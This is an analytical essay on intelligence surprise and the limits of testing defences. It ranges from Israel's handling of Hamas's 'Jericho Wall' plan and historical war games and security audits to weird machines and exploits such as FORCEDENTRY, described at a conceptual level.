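On 7 October 2023, some 5,500 attackers led by Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, crossed into Israel through 114 breaches in the border fence, according to army figures reported in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had held versions of the attack plan for five years.

A fairly general version of Hamas's attack plan reached Israeli intelligence in 2018. In May 2022 Military Intelligence obtained a detailed version, which it called "Jericho Wall". The plan was to overrun the Gaza Division, the army formation guarding the border, and attack the towns and bases behind it. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, which draws on testimony to an official review, gives the fullest account of how the army handled the plan. Most senior officers who discussed it took it as a guide to the force Hamas hoped to build,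 rather than something Hamas was about to do. The Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022 and took no further measures. That November, a Southern Command planning document of about 60 pages devoted one page to a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid".

Several beliefs supported that judgement. Senior officers thought that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement, a belief Hamas encouraged. They regarded its roughly 15,000 rockets as the main threat and focused most of their intelligence effort on them. The plan was also far bigger than anything Southern Command had prepared for. The command's worst case was an attack without warning by several dozen people at six to eight crossing points. The real attack had at least 14 times as many breaches and something like a hundred times as many people. The planners had failed to imagine an attack on this scale, but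 they had Hamas's plan, which could have corrected them.

Knowledge of the plan was patchy. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he learned of it only after the war began. The head of operations was never briefed on it, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*. Some senior officers read the 2022 version without knowing about the one from 2018. People familiar with the review told Ynet that commanders might have asked for more troops if they had known Hamas had been developing the idea for five or six years.

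Two or three junior non-commissioned officers in Military Intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. Shortly before the attack, one of them, known as "V.", wrote in an email quoted by the Institute for Defense Analyses that Hamas had practised the plan and that it was no longer only on paper. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer had told V. that she was describing a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. When she raised the alarm again in late September, he put off the discussion until after the Sukkot holiday, and Hamas attacked the morning after the holiday ended.

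In the weeks before the attack, the army set up red teams to question its own belief that Hamas was deterred. At the end of September they reported that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation, which was close to what Military Intelligence already thought. Their further conclusions were due in November.

The inquiries so far mostly agree that Israel dismissed the plan. The Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, concluded that it had not considered the plan a realistic threat (Michigan Public, 2025). The army published its own investigations in February 2025 and judged the surprise and collapse worse than in 1973, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. A committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman then reviewed the army's investigations and found a "black hole" around the Jericho Wall document, All Israel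 News reported. Critics complained that the committee had not investigated the plans itself.

Another retired general, Roni Numa, took on that job and in July 2026 was still asking why the army had failed to understand the plans, Israel National News reported. All of these inquiries were carried out by bodies examining themselves or by panels that the army appointed. On 25 November 2026 Israel's parliament gave first approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a bill for an independent state commission, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). The bill must pass three more rounds of voting, and the commission could change parts of this account, especially on what political leaders knew.

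### Betts and the cost of each cure

Shmuel Bar, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy in 2025, reserves "fundamental surprise" for a scenario that nobody had considered possible. He thinks such surprises should be rare, and classes Pearl Harbor and the 1973 attack on Israel as cases of misread signals. If he is right, a government that wants to avoid surprise mainly needs to take its own warnings more seriously. The political scientist Richard Betts explained in 1978 why that is hard to do.

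In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts argued that the worst failures come mostly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less from analysts who overlook data. He found that each of the usual remedies either is impractical, because leaders have so little time, or creates new problems.

The drawbacks are clear in the Israeli cases. Under worst-case analysis, Israel would have called up its reserves whenever Egypt held an exercise, until the government could no longer afford it or stopped believing the analysts. A devil's advocate has to disagree with everything, so a busy commander can ignore him even when he is right. Merging agencies would bring scattered information together but remove the second opinion. The red teams of September 2023 also suggest that people with permission to disagree may still draw the same conclusion from the same evidence.

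Betts concluded that some intelligence failures are inevitable, but that doesn't mean intelligence usually fails. According to the introduction to an interview with him on the US Army War College's site War Room, thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones.

### What the foiled plots add

James Wirtz, another scholar of intelligence, coined the term "first law of intelligence failure" for the pattern that after a surprise attack, investigators always find that some warning had been in the system. All three cases above fit this pattern. But a study of disasters alone can't show that the warnings were useful. Suppose an embassy receives some report of a threat in nine weeks out of ten, whatever its enemies are doing. Investigators will then find a warning from the same week for 90 percent of attacks. They won't see that 90 percent of the weeks without attacks also had warnings, because they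 examine only the files from weeks with attacks.

In *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) made a rough attempt to compare possible warning signs before crises with those in quieter years. They studied American diplomatic cables about Iran and Afghanistan from 1973 to 1979, a period that ended with the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, both of which caught Washington largely unprepared. They used a language model to turn each cable into 1,024 numbers that reflect its meaning. They then looked for cables unlike others from the same few months, as a proxy for signals, and for sudden shifts across the whole stream of cables, as a proxy for patterns an analyst might notice. Neither was consistently more common before the crises than in the quiet years. This evidence is suggestive at best, because diplomatic cables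 are not secret intelligence, the counts depend on the software's settings, and an unusual cable may be about something irrelevant.

Dahl took a more direct approach and studied attacks that failed. *The Plots that Failed* (2011) covers 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. The plotters attempted 15 of the attacks and failed, and they called off nine. In 24 cases, the reason for failure was unclear. Police, intelligence services or others outside the plot stopped the remaining 128. The table shows what helped to stop them, and some plots count in more than one row.

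| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic plots (89) | Overseas plots (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intelligence or security work abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted calls or messages | 11 | 6 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounters with police or border officers | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Threats the plotters made in public | 5 | 0 |

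The table has no row for an analyst who imagined the attack or pieced it together from scattered clues. Dahl concluded that this almost never happens. In the Fort Dix case of 2006 and 2007, a group of men planning to shoot soldiers at a base in New Jersey took a video of their weapons training to a shop to have it copied onto a DVD. The video worried the clerk, who told the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months before making arrests. Nobody had to think of an attack on Fort Dix in advance. Even the Manila plot to blow up a dozen airliners was discovered because the plotters started a fire in their flat.

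Dahl argues that even a precise warning is not enough unless leaders are willing to act on it, and his book pairs disasters with successes. Six months after Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers were reading parts of Japan's naval code and knew that an attack was coming against a place called "AF". They suspected that AF was Midway, so they had the garrison there report by radio that its water plant had broken down. They soon intercepted a Japanese message that AF was short of water, which confirmed their guess. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted the codebreakers and sent his carriers to wait near Midway, where they sank four Japanese carriers. In another success, the FBI had an informant in a group that was planning to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two New York tunnels, and arrested the plotters in June 1993.

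These pairs support Dahl's argument, but both successes came within months after a disaster. Dahl's 2008 Belfer Center brief, *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, says that the World Trade Center bombing of February 1993 pushed the authorities to look for similar groups and made senior officials more willing to listen. Leaders may listen best just after ignoring warnings has led to disaster, and Dahl has less to say about how to make them listen before that. He and Betts disagree less than they seem to on this, since both put much of the blame on leaders who dismiss good warnings. In 2022 the Israelis had Hamas's detailed attack plan, though no date for it, and the people who took it seriously could not persuade anyone senior.

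Dahl acknowledges that the data on foiled plots also have a selection problem. They leave out successful attacks, so they can't give a success rate or show that informants are the reason plots fail. Informants may be just as common around plots that succeed. A year before the June 1993 case, the FBI had used the same informant to watch some of the same circle, but it dropped him months before the World Trade Center bombing. Some of the 176 plots might not have led to attacks even if the police hadn't intervened. Dahl's examples include six men from Lackawanna, New York, who had trained with al Qaeda but were not planning any attack when the FBI arrested them.

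The plotters who get caught are probably also the less capable ones. Dahl wrote in 2008 that none of the recently foiled plots was the work of al Qaeda's "first team". Tips and informants work well against plotters who expose themselves to outsiders, for example by taking a training video to a shop, but they are much less effective against a group that confides in nobody outside it.

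## Exercises and covert tests that missed real attacks

Informants can report little about attackers who confide in nobody, but defenders can test their defences by staging an attack themselves. Navies hold mock battles, and airports use undercover passengers. The result of such a test depends on who plays the attacker, what the rules forbid and what the referees measure. Sometimes a real attack follows, and we can compare it with the test.

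### Yarnell's raid on Oahu, 1932

The U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932), Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell's own report on the February 1932 exercise, describes a messier experiment than the popular story does. In that story, Yarnell proved that carriers could surprise Pearl Harbor, and the navy ignored him until the Japanese did the same thing. American Heritage's *Early Warning* tells it roughly this way and says his dive-bombers attacked ships at anchor.

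The exercise was a practice invasion in which a "Blue" force had to retake Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, from a "Black" garrison. Yarnell commanded Blue's aircraft and wanted to destroy Black's planes before the troops landed. Before dawn on Sunday 7 February he launched about 150 aircraft from two carriers, and they made mock attacks on airfields, a barracks and two depots against slight opposition. He listed no ship in the harbour as a target, so the raid could not test what aircraft might do to a moored fleet, or whether torpedoes would run in shallow water.

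The defenders also had some warning and had taken precautions. The U.S. Navy's written problem for the exercise set the start at 5 a.m. on 6 February, with Blue at least 500 miles from Pearl Harbor, so everyone on Oahu must have expected the mock war to begin that weekend. Time's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* mentions patrols along the coast against a surprise landing. Black's airmen had spread their real bombers around smaller fields and put dummy planes on one of the main fields, where Yarnell's pilots strafed them. They had also moved the ammunition that fifteen of Yarnell's bombers came to destroy. The army in Hawaii did much worse at such precautions in December 1941.

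The umpires ruled that a submarine had damaged one of Yarnell's carriers on the first morning, and by the evening of 10 February they had cut his air force to 52 planes. He complained that umpires' rules "often react in artificial, misleading, or unforeseen ways". According to American Heritage, the umpires doubted in their final report that carriers could attack Oahu "in the face of strong defensive aviation" without risking serious damage and heavy losses of aircraft.

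One of the exercise's safety rules helped produce that conclusion by requiring Yarnell's pilots to take off much nearer the island than they would have in wartime. His carriers launched about 40 miles out, close to where several of Black's submarines were waiting, and had to steam slowly into the wind as the planes took off. The Japanese carriers in 1941 launched from more than 200 miles away. The umpires may have judged the danger to Yarnell's ships correctly, but the rule had created part of that danger.

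According to the report, Yarnell thought a real enemy would most likely base aircraft on the outlying islands and keep its carriers out of range. He doubted that any nation would ever have enough carriers to justify risking them against shore defences. Although he had just carried out the carrier attack in the exercise, he still expected an enemy to value carriers as an American admiral would. Japan later risked six carriers in its attack on Pearl Harbor.

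Senior admirals did draw lessons, according to War Room, but these were largely about the carriers and escorts that the navy would need for its own next campaign. Written warnings about the danger to Oahu also continued. In their March 1941 warning, the U.S. Army and Navy's *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941), the Hawaiian airmen added that a successful raid might prevent an American offensive in the western Pacific for a long time. The airmen lacked patrol aircraft, which another exercise would not have supplied.

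### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, more than 13,500 American service members took part in a $250 million experiment that combined live troops with computer simulations. According to the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the aim was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly, along with several supporting ideas.

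*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account from both sides. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led a red team of 90 people against a Blue staff of 350. His team played the forces of a hostile Gulf state in a scenario set in 2007. General Buck Kernan, who ran the command, had picked Van Riper as a "devious sort of guy" and had announced beforehand that Red could win.

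Blue sent Red an ultimatum with a deadline. Van Riper took this to mean that an invasion was coming, so he struck first. He fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats packed with explosives. In five or ten minutes he sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

Blue had received warnings. On 15 July, Blue intelligence judged that Red was practising near-simultaneous missile strikes on a valuable American ship, according to a summary quoted in Van Riper's after-action report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). On 26 July, Red rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use and saw no reaction. The Pentagon released part of the report in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game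 Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

Kernan had the fleet refloated because real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise a landing. The controllers left four ships sunk, none of them a major warship or a landing ship. According to Van Riper, they chose which ships to restore by working out which ones Blue needed to continue.

The second round was barely a contest, although restarting a war game is normal and players can learn from replaying it. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders to his chief of staff. Red had to expose air-defence equipment so that Blue could destroy it, and could not shoot at the transport planes bringing in troops. The controllers also refused Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons. He stepped down as commander six days into the exercise. On 5 August, when Blue found that it lacked the strength to take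 four defended islands, the controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Zenko quotes the command's final report, which conceded that Red's free play had been "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

Some of the restrictions were in place before the fighting began. Red had planned to lay mines and fire missiles from unidentified merchant ships while Blue was still building up its forces, but the controllers started the game with those forces already in the Gulf. Red could not begin an attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. because there were too few staff to run the simulation around the clock. One version of the night rules let Blue, but not Red, start a fight on land.

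Kernan defended the exercise at a press briefing that September. The transcript, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), gives reasons to doubt that the opening battle revealed much. The live ships had to keep to fixed training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match, although the navy would normally have stayed well over the horizon. The simulated ships' automatic defences had also begun firing at commercial traffic, so the technicians switched some of them off.

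Van Riper had a partial answer. A retired naval officer rescored the battle without any of the hits from air-launched missiles, which a fault in the model had made impossible to shoot down, and Blue lost only one fewer ship. But rescoring could not show what would have happened if the fleet had been over the horizon. The opening attack is therefore weak evidence that a real carrier group would have lost, and the rest of the exercise, which was scripted, is no evidence that the new concepts would have won.

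The referees also shared some of Blue's beliefs. Red's commanders knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so they relied on couriers, and air-traffic towers signalled to planes with flashing lights. Some of the exercise staff assumed that once Blue had destroyed certain communications sites, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could listen to. They dropped this assumption only after Red's staff gave them detailed briefings. If Red's staff had not persisted, the simulation would have credited Blue with intelligence it could not have collected.

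Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked Kernan what the exercise had taught that could be applied to Iraq, The Spokesman-Review reported. The invasion the following year did not test Van Riper's opening attack, because Iraq had hardly any navy left. The U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002) compares Millennium Challenge with Japan's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway, in which umpires cancelled the sinking of Japanese carriers. The parallel is imperfect, because in the usual account of the rehearsal, bombers based on the island sank the carriers. In the battle, those bombers hit none of the four Japanese carriers, and planes from the American carriers sank them all. The umpires may have been right about the bombers and still have dismissed a useful warning about the danger to the fleet.

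### A well-rated nuclear site

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores much of America's bomb-grade uranium, and in 2012 it had a security budget of about $150 million. Early on 28 July that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences, defaced the uranium storehouse and beat on its wall with a hammer. Guards heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. The first officer to arrive told investigators that he had not noticed the intruders until they walked up to his car and surrendered.

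Until then the site had a reputation as one of the better-performing American nuclear weapons plants. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), federal officials based their ratings on quarterly reports, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments. When staff tested security equipment, they checked only that a device was sending a "feed", not that all its features worked. One feature had been broken for so long that nobody could say when it had failed. Had it worked, the guards would probably have detected the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone.

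An outside review in May 2012 found that the systems in place gave a high probability of detecting an intruder. The alarms at the storehouse did go off, but the review had covered only the alarm system, and the weak part of the defence was how people responded. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another used a movable camera, against the rules, and missed the intruders although they appeared on his screen. A fixed camera that covered the spot had been broken for about six months. Officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody had worked out the combined effect of the faults.

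Anyone at Y-12 could have imagined an intruder with bolt cutters. In the terms used for the bank vault, the site had accepted the danger but failed to act on it, and it tested parts of the defence where that failure did not show. A test that ran from a stranger reaching the outer fence to a guard detaining him would have been much more likely to reveal the failure.

Such a test works only if the guards don't know what is coming, and at Y-12 they sometimes did. In 2004 the Inspector General reported that two members of the guard force had seen computer simulations of four scenarios before a test. The report also cited accounts of improper conduct around tests at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s. A month after the 2012 break-in, a federal inspector examining the site found a copy of the next day's written test for the guards in a patrol vehicle, and the inspectors had to rewrite it, according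 to the DOE Office of Inspector General. Supervisors and officers had already received copies with the answers, so a good score on the original test would have been weak evidence of what the guards knew. Investigators found no evidence of an attempt to cheat but questioned the credibility of the contractors who denied it, as reported in Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012).

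### Rehearsing for influenza

Pandemic planning offers a comparison from outside security. A virus does not study the defences, so an opponent's cunning cannot explain a rehearsal that goes wrong.

British governments had practised for a pandemic many times. The largest recent exercise, Cygnus, took place in October 2016 and involved more than 900 people. Its scenario was a severe influenza that had already been spreading for weeks, with enough sick and dying people to overwhelm hospitals and care homes. The participants had to cope with these consequences, but did not have to decide whether or how to stop the disease from spreading.

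The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Planners relied too heavily on influenza as a model for other diseases, though it was reasonable to fear, having caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. National strategy largely assumed that a new pandemic virus would spread whatever the government did, so there was little reason to rehearse mass testing, contact tracing or a lockdown. As a result, officials had done little planning for these measures, which dominated 2020.

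Health officials had considered a coronavirus. In February 2016 they held a smaller exercise, Alice, based on an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus that had spread seriously in South Korea the year before. Participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation for different kinds of contact, but little came of it. The influenza exercise had also produced useful warnings about care homes and hospital capacity, but by June 2020 officials had completed only eight of its 22 recommendations, a failure that a better choice of scenario would not have fixed.

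The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and the use of red teams to challenge official thinking. Red teams deal more directly with the choice of disease, because the people who wrote the influenza strategy would probably choose influenza again if they also wrote the exercise scenario.

### When the testers got through

In contrast, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported in June 2015. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The department reassigned the acting head of the screening agency the day the report came out.

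The department's inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress that the testers were auditors with no special training in the work, and that the failures involved the machines, the procedures and the staff. The testers' lack of training makes the result more convincing. A highly skilled attacker might have found the one weak spot in a good defence, but the fact that auditors got through 96 percent of the time suggests that the defence was weak overall. The screeners had no notice, and no later stage of the test depended on the checkpoint succeeding.

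The tests showed a real weakness in screening but very little about the risk to an ordinary passenger. They measured how often screeners caught someone trying to smuggle a weapon, not how many people try or how many give up because they expect to be searched. In the fourteen years after September 2001, nobody brought down an American airliner with a bomb, although the screeners of 2015 would apparently have missed most bombs. The two men who came closest, with explosives in a shoe and in underwear, had boarded in Paris and Amsterdam.

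### How much a pass is worth

If guards stop all 60 mock intruders in a test, the true chance of getting past them could still be about 5 percent. This figure comes from a rough statistical rule. When no trial ends in failure, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the results is about three divided by the number of trials. After ten trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about a quarter, and many expensive exercises amount to only one trial.

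This arithmetic also assumes that real intruders resemble the mock ones. If a site has ten ways in and the rules let testers try eight, a perfect score on those eight does not show whether the other two are secure, however many trials are run. Real intruders look for the unguarded route rather than choosing at random, so the defence is about as good as its weakest route.

Most restrictions have a decent reason. Yarnell's pilots could have drowned, Kernan had borrowed transport planes for 36 hours, and the officers who rejected NORAD's hijacked-airliner scenario in 2001 wanted to keep the exercise focused on Korea. The mistake is reporting the result without the restriction. This is easy to do because the people who know what the rules excluded have often left by the time a minister or general reads the summary.

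An exercise that the defenders fail is usually more informative than one they pass, because a single successful break-in shows that a route exists. But the rules can also create a false failure, as they may have done when the software placed Blue's fleet beside an enemy coast. The sensible response is to fix the artificial part and run the attack again.

Computer networks ought to be the best place to find out how well exercises predict real attacks, because companies and governments hire red teams to break into them so often. A convincing study would record, before any real intrusion, which routes the red team tried, which ones worked and which ones the client had ruled out. Researchers would then follow the same organisations for several years to see how real intruders got in. But organisations repair the holes that a red team finds, so a useful exercise can look like a bad prediction.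 The study would therefore need to compare similar organisations that did and didn't make the repairs. Some real intrusions also never come to light, especially where monitoring is poor, and victims would have to disclose more than they usually like to.

Short of that, a tester can say how far each restriction weakens the result. Van Riper did this in his report. He judged that pro-American bias in the exercise's simulated news channel would affect the assessment only slightly, but that the ban on chemical weapons would hamper it significantly. He rated the effect of the scripting after 29 July "very significant" and advised drawing "absolutely no conclusions" from Blue's success at shooting down ballistic missiles. By his count, Blue had fired 67 more interceptors than would have existed.

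## Why systems can do things their designers never intended

A tester can record every restriction on a test and still be wrong about what the tested system can do. People can mostly tell what a vault or an airport checkpoint can do by looking at it. This is much harder with a computer program, because one small error can let it do things that nobody designed. Security researchers call the result a weird machine, meaning the unintended computer that appears when someone drives a program into states its designers did not plan for.

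The computer scientist Sergey Bratus introduced the term "weird machine" around 2009. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* explains that the term described the most advanced hacking of the time as finding a machine inside the target and programming it with carefully made inputs.

### Exploits as programs

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes how hackers came to see their work this way. In a classic attack of the 1990s, the attacker sent a program more text than it had room for. The excess overwrote a record of where the program should go next and directed it to instructions hidden in the text. Defenders could block this by forbidding the computer to run anything stored in the part of memory that held the text. In 1997 a hacker known as Solar Designer got around the block by directing the program to useful code it already contained. By 2000 others were linking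 several pieces of such code together, and one of them, Gerardo Richarte, presented a way to write almost any program like this.

Bratus and colleagues think Solar Designer's trick was important because it showed that an attacker could reuse anything in the running program. In their view, the many people who saw it as a way to defeat one particular protection missed this.

Some security researchers treat a working exploit as a proof that a system can perform a computation its owners thought impossible, because the exploit makes the system perform it. Researchers have produced the opposite kind of proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, showing that it does only what its specification allows.

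The "Good Times" hoax of the 1990s shows how such beliefs can go out of date. It warned that just reading a certain email would harm a computer. Experts rightly dismissed the warning, because email was then plain text, which could not take over a computer. A few years later, email programs began to display web pages and run code embedded in messages, and the same experts had to tell people not to open emails from strangers.

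### The intended machine and the real one

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), the security researcher Thomas Dullien turned this folklore into definitions. He starts with the intended machine, the one the programmer has in mind. It consists of all the states the system is supposed to be in and the rules for moving between them. For a simple traffic light, the states are red, green and amber, and the rules set the order in which they appear.

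A programmer implements the intended machine by writing a program that makes a general-purpose computer imitate it. The computer can nearly always be in more states than the intended machine has. Suppose the traffic light's program stores the current colour in two bits, with 00 for red, 01 for green and 10 for amber. These are sane states because each represents a state of the intended machine. The computer also passes through brief in-between states when the light changes colour. Dullien calls these transitory, and they are harmless because they always lead to the intended result.

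That leaves 11, a weird state that stands for nothing. A programmer's mistake, a hardware fault or an error in copying the program could produce it. The program has no rule for this state, but it carries on applying the rules it has. If it moves to the next colour by adding one, 11 becomes 100, and the extra digit may spill into a neighbouring piece of memory that controls the pedestrian signal.

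Dullien defines a weird machine as what results when a program's normal operations act on weird states. The inputs determine which operation comes next, so whoever supplies them is in effect programming the machine. An exploit is a program for this machine that breaks one of the system's security rules. The attacker has to study the target to learn what each "instruction" does, and the instructions are often extremely awkward to use because nobody designed them as instructions.

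### One flipped bit, two designs

Dullien tests the definitions on a small imaginary device that stores secrets under passwords. Each input is a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If the password isn't already stored, the device stores the pair. If it is, the device prints the secret stored under that password and deletes the stored pair. The device holds up to 5,000 pairs.

The security rule is that an attacker should do no better than by guessing passwords. There are about 4.3 billion possible passwords, so a million attempts should give an attacker at most about one chance in 4,300 of seeing a secret someone else stored under a random password.

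Dullien then lets the attacker stop the device once, at any moment, flip one bit of its memory from 0 to 1 or back, and resume it. Attackers can flip bits in real hardware too. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the next row, a fault called Rowhammer, and in 2015 Dullien and a colleague used such flips to take over a computer.

He wrote two programs for the device. One keeps the pairs in a flat array of 5,000 numbered slots and searches them in order every time. The other, designed to be faster, keeps records of three cells each: a password, a secret and a link, which is the memory address of the next record to check.

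The links make the second version exploitable. The attacker first stores and withdraws a few pairs of his own, so that one of his records lies just before the defender's. Then he flips one bit in a link to his record, which makes the link point one cell too far along. The program now reads each value there from the cell after the correct one.

| Cell | What it really holds | What the program takes it for after the flip |
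|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker's password | Skipped |
| 2 | Attacker's secret | A password |
| 3 | Attacker's link | A secret |
| 4 | Defender's password | A link |
| 5 | Defender's secret | Unchanged |

The attacker sends his own secret as if it were a password. The program finds a match, prints the contents of cell 3 and deletes the data it treats as a record, writing the address of the next free slot into the record's link. The cell it treats as the link is cell 4, which holds the defender's random password, so the address replaces the password. In Dullien's example the address is 12. The attacker sends 12 as a password and receives the defender's secret.

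After the flip, every step in this attack is a normal operation of the device. The program never leaves its usual sequence of instructions. Defenders have put great effort into "control-flow integrity", which stops attackers from diverting a program to instructions of their choice, but it would not have stopped this attack.

The flat array holds only passwords and secrets, so a flip can change what a slot contains but not which slots the program reads. Dullien lists five changes that a flip can make, and shows that an attacker who can't flip bits could, with some extra work, get the same benefit as each change gives.

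Three of the changes leave the device in a sane state. For example, a flip can turn one stored secret into another. An attacker who knows the password for that slot could have made the same change without the flip, by withdrawing the secret and storing a new one. Getting the new one into the same slot could take up to 9,998 extra inputs, to fill 4,999 other slots with dummy pairs and then empty them. If he doesn't know the password, the flip doesn't help him, because an unknown random number with one bit changed is still an unknown random number.

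The other two changes do create weird states, leaving the device with two pairs under the same password or with a secret equal to zero. From there, the device can only stay in the same kind of state or return to a sane one when somebody withdraws the odd pair. Again, an attacker without the flip could obtain everything the device prints. One flip therefore helps an attacker no more than about 10,000 extra guesses would, or one chance in 430,000.

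### What the proof assumes

Dullien assumes without proof that the flat-array program is secure when nobody flips any bits. His attacker can flip one bit, but not in the first seven memory cells, which stand in for a processor's registers. The toy computer keeps its instructions apart from its data, so a flip can't alter the program. The list of five changes comes from reading the program, which at 45 lines is short enough for a careful reader to check. The proof also considers only what the device prints, so it does not cover side channels such as the timing of the answers.

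The proof also depends on how Dullien set up the contest between attacker and defender, in which the defender stores a secret and never withdraws it. When the flat-array program deletes a pair, it sets the password to zero but leaves the secret in memory. If the defender withdrew his secret just before the attack, the attacker could flip the last bit of the zeroed password to make it 1, then send 1 and read the old secret. Adding an instruction to erase the secret would prevent this. The proof is still valid for the contest as defined, but a buyer told only that the device was "provably safe against one bit flip" would probably expect withdrawn secrets to be safe too.

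In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019), Paykin, Mertens and colleagues object to the definitions. Dullien compares the real program with a machine in the programmer's head, which makes the comparison vague. His definition also misses some attacks. Suppose a website moves a visitor from "logged out" to "logged in" without requiring a password. The site has clearly gone wrong, but both states are sane, so no weird state is involved.

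Paykin and colleagues therefore start from the program as written in a programming language that enforces certain rules. The computer runs a translation of that program into simpler instructions, which may not enforce the same rules. They define the weird machine as everything an attacker can make the translation do that the original program could not have done in any context. This definition is more precise, and it doesn't depend on knowing what the programmer intended. But it works only if the original program is right. If the programmer wrote the wrong rule and the computer follows it exactly, an attacker can exploit the mistake without any weird machine in this sense.

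### A computer made from an image format

In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, recovered an exploit used against a Saudi activist's iPhone. It attributed the exploit, known as FORCEDENTRY, to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking tools to governments. The phone processed the malicious file when the message carrying it arrived, so the activist did not have to click on anything. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, analysed the file and judged the exploit one of the most technically sophisticated they had seen.

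The file was named as a GIF, the format used for short looping animations. Apple's code ignored the name and identified the format from the contents, so a feature meant for GIFs would accept more than 20 image formats, some of them very obscure. This file was a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for compressing scanned text.

A scanned page contains the letter "e" hundreds of times. JBIG2 can store one "e", copy it wherever it is needed, and correct each copy with a pattern of black and white dots that records how that particular "e" differed. It combines each copy with its correction using simple logical operations, one of which flips a dot in the copy wherever the correction is black.

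Engineers build processors from the same logical operations, and enough of them, arranged properly, can compute anything a computer can. This does not matter while the operations act only on the dots of a picture, but a flaw in the code let them reach memory outside it. The attackers used more than 70,000 drawing commands to assemble a small computer that could store, add and compare numbers. It then searched the phone's memory and did the arithmetic that the rest of the attack needed. Beer and Groß (2022) later called it a weird machine. It fits Dullien's definition well, since the format's designers had intended all of the operations and had only not intended them to act on memory outside the picture.

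Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021. It also restricted which image formats that part of the phone's software could open, which protects against flaws in the excluded formats, including any not yet found.

Knowing about one weird machine was not much help in predicting the next. BLASTPASS, a later attack on iPhones, also came from NSO and also used a slightly obscure image format. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes an initial hunch that the attack built another small computer from that format's features. It reports that the analysis began with writing software to see which features the file used, and that the hunch was "completely wrong".

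### What blind search turned up

People with a clear goal built FORCEDENTRY, but an automated search can also find hidden behaviour without any understanding of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm generates random designs, scores them, makes slightly altered copies of the better ones and repeats the process. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used this method to design an electronic circuit on a real chip.

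The chip had a grid of 64 by 64 cells that software could rewire, and Thompson let the search use 100 of them, in a 10 by 10 corner. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. That would be easy with a clock, but he provided none. Each cell reacted within about five billionths of a second, while one cycle of either tone lasted at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

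Thompson began with 50 random designs, none of which showed any ability to do the task. After two or three weeks and about 4,100 rounds of selection, the best circuit did it perfectly. He then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, to see which ones the circuit needed, and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

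Later analysis explained much of how the circuit worked but could not identify the physical effect that let it measure time. The whole grid appeared to be inactive during each pulse of the tone, yet the output responded correctly to the pulse's length as soon as the pulse ended.

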